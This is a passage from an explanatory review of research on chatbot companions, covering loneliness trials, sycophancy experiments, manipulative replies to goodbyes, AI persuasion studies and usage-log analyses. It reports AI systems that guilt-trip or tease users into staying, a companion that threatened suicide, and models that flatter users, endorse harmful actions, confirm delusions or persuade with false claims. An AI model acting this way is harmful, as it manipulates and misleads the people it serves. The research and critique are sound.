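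At the follow-up, two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. Participants who had given up AI for longer said they were still using it less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The benefit of going without AI may have grown because people kept up the human contact they had rediscovered, but the increase is otherwise hard to explain.

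The researchers accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial can't show how users too dependent to accept that offer would cope without AI.

### Other comparisons with people who did not use AI

A trial can also give a chatbot to people who would not otherwise have used one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned some people to talk to a companion chatbot each day for three weeks and others to play word games. It found no overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but with only 183 participants, it would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

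De Freitas describes a six-week study in which college students given an AI companion designed to support wellbeing ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than students who did not receive it. The chatbot in the Oxford trial was instead a general-purpose model with a friendlier or colder manner. The two results are compatible if a chatbot's effect depends on what its makers trained it to do.

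The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. In the trial mentioned earlier, texting a fellow student relieved loneliness more than texting a chatbot, but the students had briefly met their human partner in person, which gave the human an advantage. It's also unclear whether the chatbot could remember previous conversations. The study still gives some idea of what people may lose if a chatbot replaces a friend, but many lonely people don't have a partner like this to text.

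Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether a flattering chatbot affects how people see their friends and family. The three researchers who ran the warmth-training experiments described in the previous section also worked on this study. The team assigned 1,364 people to four groups. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a chatbot that, depending on the group, agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group used no chatbot.

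People with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family when they needed advice. People with the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for people with the agreeable one.

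This looks more like a preference shift than the result about whom people would rather confide in, because participants came to view human company itself less favourably, like the man in the first section who begins to find his colleagues tiresome because they argue back. However, participants with the agreeable chatbot did not spend less time with other people. These results also compare the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one, so they show the effect of flattery rather than the effect of using AI at all.

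### Reconciling the results

The results of the two large month-long trials seem to conflict on attachment, but the trials varied different things. In the Oxford trial, Kirk and colleagues found that the chatbot's manner and the subject of conversation both affected attachment, while Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of voice or subject on emotional dependence. The relationship-seeking chatbots in the Oxford trial did more than sound lively, whereas an expressive voice may do only that, without claiming to have feelings or asking after the user.

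The trials also measured different things. In the Oxford trial, discussing emotional topics made people confide in the chatbot more and rely on it more, by nearly 9 points, but the paper does not report that it increased separation distress. The MIT questionnaire covered needing the chatbot and being unable to bear its loss, which is closer to distress than to reliance. So neither trial has shown that merely discussing personal problems with a chatbot makes people unable to do without it. The Oxford results suggest that the chatbot's manner is the more likely cause of distress.

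The evidence on loneliness is harder to reconcile. Varying the chatbot's manner, voice or subject did not affect loneliness, nor did adding an AI companion for three weeks, but removing AI reduced it slightly. The simplest explanation is that any effect is small and comes more from using AI in place of people than from how the AI behaves. Comparing two chatbots would then miss the effect, because both take up the same time and answer the same questions.

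The trial that removed AI also offers evidence on why heavy users tend to be lonelier. If long hours with a chatbot caused their loneliness, the people who had used ChatGPT most each day should have benefited most from giving it up, but they benefited no more than lighter users. This fits a selection effect, in which lonelier people use chatbots more, although participants reported their own hours and may have misjudged them. People who had owned an account for longer did benefit more, which could mean that displacement builds up over years as asking the chatbot becomes a habit.

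None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks, so they can't show whether such habits keep growing. Researchers have followed people for longer only in observational studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion app, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, partly through less contact with people. But users chose whether to keep using the app, and nearly two-thirds of them did not answer the second survey.

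## Experiments on guilt, flattery and persuasion

The month-long trials varied a chatbot's overall manner and measured the results weeks later. Shorter experiments vary a single message or conversation, which makes it easier to tell what influenced people but harder to tell whether the influence lasted.

### Replies to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye to a chatbot, a reply that keeps him talking works against a wish he has just stated. Julian De Freitas and his co-authors audited how six companion apps reply to farewells. A GPT model played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each companion and then sending a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and judged by hand whether each one was emotionally manipulative.

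The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app built to support mental wellbeing, gave none, so a companion app can work without manipulative replies. The audit can't show why the other five apps produce them. Their developers may have written the tactics into the companions' instructions, or training may have produced them without anyone noticing.

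The researchers put the overall share at 37%, the average for the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Another version of the paper gives 43%, and leaving out Flourish can't explain that figure. The discussion in the 37% version still describes the share as "nearly half", which fits 43% better, so the researchers probably revised their count without updating that sentence.

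The manipulative replies fell into six types. The table gives an example of each type and its share of these replies. The shares add up to 107%, probably because some replies used more than one tactic. The last two columns come from experiments on people.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
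| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressing for an answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Holding the user back | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 3% | not tested | not tested |
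| None (plain goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.23 | 46 |

### Staying longer without enjoying it

In the first experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once or go on talking for up to ten minutes. (The abstract gives a total of 3,300 participants for all the experiments, though the three samples add up to 3,458.)

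All five tactics kept people longer than the plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, comes from the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply. It is large partly because hardly anyone answers a plain goodbye. The same tactic kept people for 98 seconds, compared with 16 after the plain goodbye.

Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were going. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just pretended to grab their arm, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

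The researchers also asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect on behaviour each feeling accounted for. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but none of the extra time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. Participants reported these feelings after the conversation, so some of those who stayed may have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

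A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the fear-of-missing-out reply. The reply worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation. In the longer version, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

This is good evidence of manipulation as defined earlier, because the message gave people no reason to stay and worked by withholding something. Staying longer without enjoying it more also resembles wanting without liking. However, wanting to hear the end of a sentence is a much weaker desire than craving company, and one more message satisfies it.

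The absence of guilt matters for De Freitas's proposal that companions appeal to people's drive to care for someone in distress. The needy reply, in which Jessie said she existed only for the user, kept people for the shortest time of the five replies. But participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and few people would feel responsible for someone they had just met. Someone who has confided in the same companion for two years might react differently.

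The experiment also excludes people who leave without saying goodbye. In a preliminary study of three apps, only about a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, so most departures would never trigger these tactics.

### Which tactics drive users away

In the third experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app from a fictional company, read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. As the table shows, holding the user back, claiming to be hurt and pressing for an answer all raised the intention to quit, but the other two tactics did not.

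The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest and did the imaginary company no harm. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, although De Freitas and his co-authors suggest that such tactics escape notice. The participants seem to have noticed the tactic but not minded it much. If real users react the same way, a company afraid of losing them would have a reason to use teasing rather than crude appeals to guilt.

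The participants in this experiment weren't using a companion app they could quit, and real users may tolerate more from a companion they are fond of. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) gives some idea of what such users put up with. It reports interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared extracts from their chats, so the researchers could read the companions' exact words.

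The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and moved the relationship forward unprompted. Some begged for love or started unwanted sexual exchanges. When one participant suggested ending the relationship, the companion threatened suicide. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that use people's impulse to look after a relationship to benefit the product.

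These accounts show that needy behaviour also occurs in long relationships, where guilt has more to work on. They can't show how common it is or whether it kept anyone from leaving. The researchers found participants through Reddit, Discord and RedNote, a Chinese social network, and wrote to some people because they had already posted about their experiences. People with a dramatic story to tell are more likely to post one. (A later section covers laws against features of this kind.)

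### How often chatbots take the user's side

People tend to enjoy flattery, unlike guilt trips. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how often 11 AI models and people endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open ones.

The researchers used three collections of text. The first had 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

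According to the paper, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the ordinary requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper describes its bars, which average 48, as differences from that baseline. The models' rate was therefore probably about 87%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

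These percentages count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model took a clear side on only about 885 of the 3,027 ordinary requests, but when it did, it usually sided with the user. The human rate of 0% on the Reddit posts follows from how the researchers chose them, but crowdworkers gave similar results, so the judgement doesn't depend on one forum's views.

### One flattering exchange

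Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in one of four quarrels, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them used a version that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other half used one that did not.

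After discussing a real quarrel with the flattering version, people rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effect on willingness to repair was two to three times as large in imagined quarrels, but the result from real quarrels is the better guide because it is easy to give up on an apology to an imaginary person.

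The researchers also examined letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had received a disapproving response, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether anyone made peace.

One possible explanation is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and focused less on that person's perspective. Someone who hears only about his own feelings for eight rounds has little reason to consider how his colleague feels.

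In the live conversations, participants rated the flattering chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Some described it as objective or honest. Competition for customers therefore probably restrains flattery less than it restrains guilt trips. The intention to return is the closest these experiments come to showing a change in desire, but the researchers measured it within minutes and did not check who came back.

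Making a reply warmer did not change its effect on how people judged the quarrel. Telling participants that a human had written it made no difference to their judgement either, although they trusted a supposed human more. Whether the reply took their side apparently mattered more than its tone or supposed author. Telling users that they are talking to an AI would therefore do little to protect them from flattery.

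All three experiments lacked a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval, so they compared approval with disapproval. Criticism may therefore have caused some of the difference by making people humbler than they would otherwise have been. The effect could be smaller for someone choosing between a flattering chatbot and no chatbot. But flattery also had worse results than neutral replies in the three-week trial described in the previous section.

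A short exchange with an AI can also help people. In the experiment mentioned earlier, an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did. But a stranger is a modest standard, and someone who talks to an AI companion instead of calling a friend they have quarrelled with may still lose the friend, even if they feel better that night.

### AI against expert persuaders

Changing someone's mind is a harder test of influence than agreeing with them. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or competitively. The researchers, from institutions including the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants.

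In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included randomly chosen laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

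AI moved people by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, the tournament winners by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and laypeople by 4.7. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them argue against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. These debaters used more facts afterwards but did not become significantly more persuasive.

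The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated strongly with how much participants changed their views, whether or not the claims were true. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

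This influence differs from a companion's. Slowing the AI down reduced how strong people found its arguments nearly twice as much as it reduced how understood they felt. Human persuaders who relied on stories or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts. Most of what the AI did counts as persuasion under the definitions given earlier, because it offered reasons. False claims are the exception, because they can lead people to make choices based on beliefs they would otherwise reject.

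### Opinions, donations and lasting desires

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves.

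A gift is behaviour, but it may reflect a new belief rather than a new desire, as may the earlier result about whom people would confide in. Someone who already wanted children to be safe may give because he learns that a small sum does more than he thought. Opinions about policy can change in the same way. A woman who wants cheaper housing may stop supporting rent control after hearing that it reduces supply, and still want cheaper housing.

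Following up later is one way to distinguish a new desire from a new reason, because people who have come to care more about a charity should keep giving when nobody is arguing with them. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment. Those who had talked to the AI or the canvassers gave no detectably larger share of a new sum than the control group did.

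Opinions had also mostly returned to where they started. Among the 2,782 people who rated their policy views again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one short conversation is still remarkable and could matter in a large electorate, but it is much too small to suggest that a conversation with an AI usually changes what a person cares about.

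The fading is weaker evidence about companions because their users keep returning, and an effect that mostly disappears within months could persist if conversations renew it every evening. The participants were also talking to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. But repetition can also weaken an influence, as the falling ratings of the friendliest chatbots in the Oxford trial suggest.

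### Whether more capable models influence people more

If influence grows with capability, current experiments understate what future companions could do. The persuasion experiments offer slight evidence that it does. They used six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. But the researchers did not set out to compare models by capability, and a model can be more persuasive for other reasons, such as writing longer replies.

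Their result about speed suggests the opposite. The same model lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when it had to write as little and as slowly as they did, so much of its superhuman performance came from writing more and faster, which older models could also do. Capability probably still mattered, because matching world-class debaters at their own pace requires knowing a great deal about the subject. A better model might also fit more claims into each reply, but people can only read so much, and the experiments do not show when extra claims stop helping.

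There is even less reason to expect a close link with capability for flattery and farewells. Cheng and colleagues measured 11 models but tested people's reactions to only one flattering version at a time, so their experiments can't show whether flattery from a more capable model works better. Such a model might flatter more selectively, for example by remembering which quarrels a user feels guilty about, but none of these experiments gave a chatbot enough time to learn that. The farewell that held people longest required no intelligence, because the researchers wrote it in advance and Jessie sent the same sentence to everyone.

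## Usage logs and surveys

The experiments described so far tested how chatbots affect people who had agreed to take part in a study. They don't show how many people choose to use AI for company, or how many become attached to it. To find out, researchers can survey people or analyse the conversations that AI companies store.

### How many people use AI for company

In the UK survey described in the first section, 33% of adults had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and Kirk and colleagues report that 8% did so weekly. The question was broad enough to count both a woman who once complained to ChatGPT about her landlord and a man who considers himself married to his chatbot.

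Fewer people use purpose-built companions than the survey's figure of 5% suggests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses the same data, explains that the figures for each type of product cover only people who had used AI for company. That group is a third of adults, so 5% of it is less than 2% of all adults.

Even the 33% may be too high. The sample matched the census, but its members had signed up to talk to a chatbot for a study, which people who dislike AI are less likely to do.

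Other surveys give similar figures for different questions. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, reports that 31% of regular users turn to language models for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems. This figure excludes people who rarely or never use language models, so the share of all adults is probably lower.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that in each round, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, which many people would not call companionship. The average frequency of social use did not change significantly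 over the year.

| Source | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | The same, daily | 4% |
| Enock and Margetts | Regular UK users of language models | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Folk and Dunn | Adults in four English-speaking countries | Life advice, social conversation or companionship in the past four months | 26–30% |

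Estimates for teenagers can be much higher. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that put AI companionship as high as 70% among American teenagers. Such figures depend heavily on the wording of the question. If respondents are asked whether they have ever tried an AI companion, the figure will include people who used one once for a few minutes. Among the UK adults who had used AI for company in the past year, only about one in eight did so daily, so a very high figure for any use is compatible with a much lower one for habitual use.

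### How software labels conversations

AI companies use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, because having staff read millions of private chats would be slow and intrusive. In these studies, each classifier is a language model with written instructions about what to look for.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 classifiers for OpenAI. One returns yes, no or unsure for whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name, such as "honey". Five broad classifiers run first, covering loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. The software runs the narrower classifiers, which detect specific behaviour such as a user expressing affection, only if a related broad one detects something. This greatly reduces the computing needed, because most conversations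 have little emotional content, but the software never runs the narrower classifiers on conversations that the broad ones miss.

The labels describe what people type or say, which is only indirect evidence of how they feel. Someone who writes "I couldn't live without you" after ChatGPT fixes a spreadsheet is probably not dependent on it. Users who are dependent may also never mention it. To check the labels, the researchers compared them with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations that triggered the classifiers, so the labels seem to be related to how users feel about ChatGPT.

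### A small group of heavy users

Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than three million conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and selected everyone who was among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day of the study. These people triggered every classifier more often than a random sample of voice users did, and triggered the pet-name classifier more than twice as often.

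Even among heavy users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. The researchers examined about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. The typical user triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of conversations or not at all. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would therefore be a poor measure of emotional use among the people who matter most for the claim about dependence.

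These figures don't show how common emotional use is among all ChatGPT users, because the researchers chose people who talked to it a lot. Voice users are also unusual, since in a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most classifiers flagged spoken conversations three to ten times as often as typed ones.

The researchers also followed heavy users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional content mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a small minority. If regular use steadily deepened attachment, we would expect that share to rise for more users. But the researchers had selected people on a day of unusually heavy use, which may also have been unusually emotional, in which case some decline would follow anyway. They could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in users' lives caused the rise among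 the minority.

### OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment

OpenAI's later *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of all people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, as do 0.03% of messages. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is much closer to harmful dependence than the companionship the surveys asked about.

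ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around that time, so 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people a week. The yearly number could be much larger if different people show these signs each week, or about the same if the same people show them every week.

Classifiers have trouble with rare conditions because even a tiny error rate among healthy users can produce as many false alarms as there are real cases. If 1,000 in every million users were truly attached, a classifier that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else would flag 800 attached users and about 700 others. Nearly half of the flags would be false alarms, and the estimated rate would be 0.15% when the true rate was 0.10%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, but it does not give the error rates behind its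 0.15% figure. Outsiders can't check the figure because only the company has the conversations.

According to the same announcement, an update to GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, reduced undesirable replies to emotionally reliant users by about 80%. For example, if a user says he prefers talking to AI, the updated model is supposed to encourage him to keep up his human relationships. This figure measures the model's replies and doesn't show that users became less attached. The clinicians who helped design the changes agreed on which replies were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

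Dependent users should be distressed when they lose access, so outages provide evidence of dependence that does not come from a company's classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute studied a Reddit community of Character.AI users. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times their usual rate of about 33 an hour, and many were negative. People complain when any popular service goes down, so the surge alone is weak evidence, but some posters described anxiety and lost sleep. The next section covers posts by people who call themselves addicted.

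### Disempowering conversations with Claude

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has looked for a broader kind of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as disempowered if they have false beliefs, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could cause one of these problems.

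The researchers used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each problem in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four things that might make the problems worse, including the user's emotional attachment and reliance. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so they could see the patterns without reading anyone's messages.

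The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation as mild would be off by more than one level only on the severe ones.

The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second.

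About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some conversations about relationships, Claude told users that their partners were toxic and that they should leave. In others, it wrote messages to partners or relatives for users to send word for word. A few users who sent such messages later said they regretted it, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

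One summary describes users who consulted Claude before nearly every action, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". They dismissed their families or therapists as unhelpful and worried about reaching the message limit. The researchers analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. If all of these came from the week's sample, they would make up about 0.26% of it.

Sharma and colleagues found no clear case in which Claude had replaced a user's own value judgements. This is weak evidence against preference shifts, because they could identify such a case only if the user noticed it and mentioned it in the same conversation. A user whose desires had changed might see nothing wrong and so not mention it.

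The study also offers evidence on whether training on user feedback encourages harm. Among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower them got a thumbs-up more often than average. In the experiment described earlier, Williams and colleagues assumed that some users would reward harmful validation, and this result suggests that real users do. It is only a correlation, and users may have liked other things about these conversations. But Anthropic also tested a model it had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

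In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't claim to know whether the cause was the newer versions of Claude released at about that time, a change in who gave feedback, or a change in how much people trusted AI.

### Why heavy users might be lonelier

None of these logs can show whether chatbots make people lonely. If surveys find more loneliness among heavy users, the selection effect described in the first section may be the cause.

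| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| Everyone else | 160 | 720 | 18% |

The survey could have produced this table even if the chatbot harmed nobody. This would happen if 200 of the 1,000 were lonely to begin with, and a fifth of them became heavy users compared with a tenth of the others. The same table would also result if 18% of both the heavy users and everyone else were lonely at first, and heavy use then made another 18 people lonely.

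A third possibility is that something else causes both. For example, a man who loses his job loses daily contact with colleagues and has more free time, which he may spend talking to a chatbot.

### Character.AI users with few friends

The link between heavy use and low wellbeing does not hold for everyone. For a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Stanford University researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also donated their complete chat histories. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people who used the app more intensely seemed at first to have higher wellbeing, but among those with few friends or relatives to confide in, more intense use went with lower wellbeing. This association was strongest when companionship was their main reason for using the app.

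The researchers also found that people understate how much they use the app for company. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason, yet just over half described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". More than 80% of the donated chat sessions centred on emotional and social support. This last figure may be too high for users in general, because people who donate their chats are unusual. The researchers also used language models to classify the chats, and on an app built around fictional characters, a model might misclassify a scene in which one character comforts another as a user seeking comfort.

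People who told the chatbots more sensitive things about themselves also had lower wellbeing. The researchers find this striking because confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better. They suggest that chatbots can't confide in return and may respond badly to emotional conversations. But people in serious trouble have more sensitive things to tell, so they would disclose more even if the chatbot did them no harm.

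Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, says that in many cases people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. The survey measured use and wellbeing at the same time, so it doesn't establish that using AI made people lonelier. Its results about people with few friends would also appear if the loneliest of them turned to the app most. The year-long survey of Character.AI users described earlier is better evidence of which leads to the other, although many participants dropped out.

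### Replika users before and after

Other research tracks how people change after they start using a companion. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland analysed public Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 active Replika users, from a year before each person first mentioned the app to a year after, and compared the changes with those in similar users who had not mentioned it. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. The Replika users also wrote more about relationships.

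This design accounts for one form of selection. If Replika users had always been lonelier than other people, they would have sounded lonelier in the first year too, and the comparison would adjust for that. The university describes the study as one of the first long-term causal examinations of how AI companions affect mental health.

But a before-and-after comparison is much less reliable when people start using something because their lives have just changed. The researchers also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions, many of whom had turned to them during loneliness, grief or a relationship breakdown. If a man's wife leaves him in March and he downloads Replika in April, his posts will probably be sadder afterwards regardless of the app's effect on him. Matching him with someone who wrote similar posts in February would not solve this, because that person did not go through a separation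 in March.

The measure also has a weakness, because the first time someone mentions Replika on Reddit may be when they join a group that discusses loneliness and relationships with AI. They would then write more about these subjects even if they felt no worse. A regular questionnaire would avoid this problem because everyone would answer the same questions wherever they posted.

Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that an undemanding companion makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that people gradually stop reaching out. This would be a preference shift, similar to the earlier experiment in which people who used a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives. The Reddit posts can't confirm this explanation because they don't show why people withdrew.

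### Who was lonely first

Folk and Dunn asked people every four months for a year how often they had used chatbots socially and how emotionally isolated they had felt, to try to establish which came first. Isolation and chatbot use each seemed to lead to the other. People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those whose use increased tended to feel more isolated in the following survey.

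However, the second result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. It appeared when they used a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Chatbots may make people feel isolated without making them lose any relationships, which the single question would detect more easily. The result may also have been a fluke, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

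The researchers also asked about major life events, such as moving house or a breakup. These events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use, which makes them less likely to explain the results and gives some reason to doubt the story of the man whose wife leaves in March. But a survey every four months could miss a burst of use that began the week after a breakup and ended before the next survey. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and those who became most isolated may have been the most likely to stop answering.

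Even in a well-timed survey, people decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while the others went about their normal lives. The people who talked to chatbots ended up lonelier. If the groups were similar at the start, selection can't explain this. The result agrees with the earlier trial in which people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI for two weeks.

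An experiment this large could usually detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, assuming few people dropped out. That is half the size of the already small effect in the trial of giving up AI. So the increase in loneliness found from chatbot use may have been small, and selection could still account for most of the gap between heavy users and everyone else.

The size of the effect matters because Stanford HAI warns of a vicious circle, in which lonely people turn to chatbots, lose contact with others and become lonelier still. Suppose that each standard deviation of extra loneliness raises someone's chatbot use by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of extra use raises loneliness by 0.1. A setback that made him lonelier by 1 standard deviation would lead to 0.3 of extra use, which would add 0.03 to his loneliness, and each further round would add much less.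 The final increase would be

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.3 \times 0.1} \approx 1.03$$

so the circle would make his setback only about 3% worse. These numbers are invented, but they show that two effects can reinforce each other without getting out of hand. The circle would be far more damaging if both effects were strong, for example in someone who has nobody else to talk to and spends every evening with a companion. The Stanford survey gives some reason to suspect that such people fare worse, but to measure the effect on them, researchers would have to run a trial that recruited them specifically.

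## Reported addiction, grief, lawsuits and new laws

Some people who believe a chatbot has harmed them have described their experiences on Reddit, and several families have described theirs in court. These accounts contain more detail than surveys or usage logs.

### People who call themselves addicted

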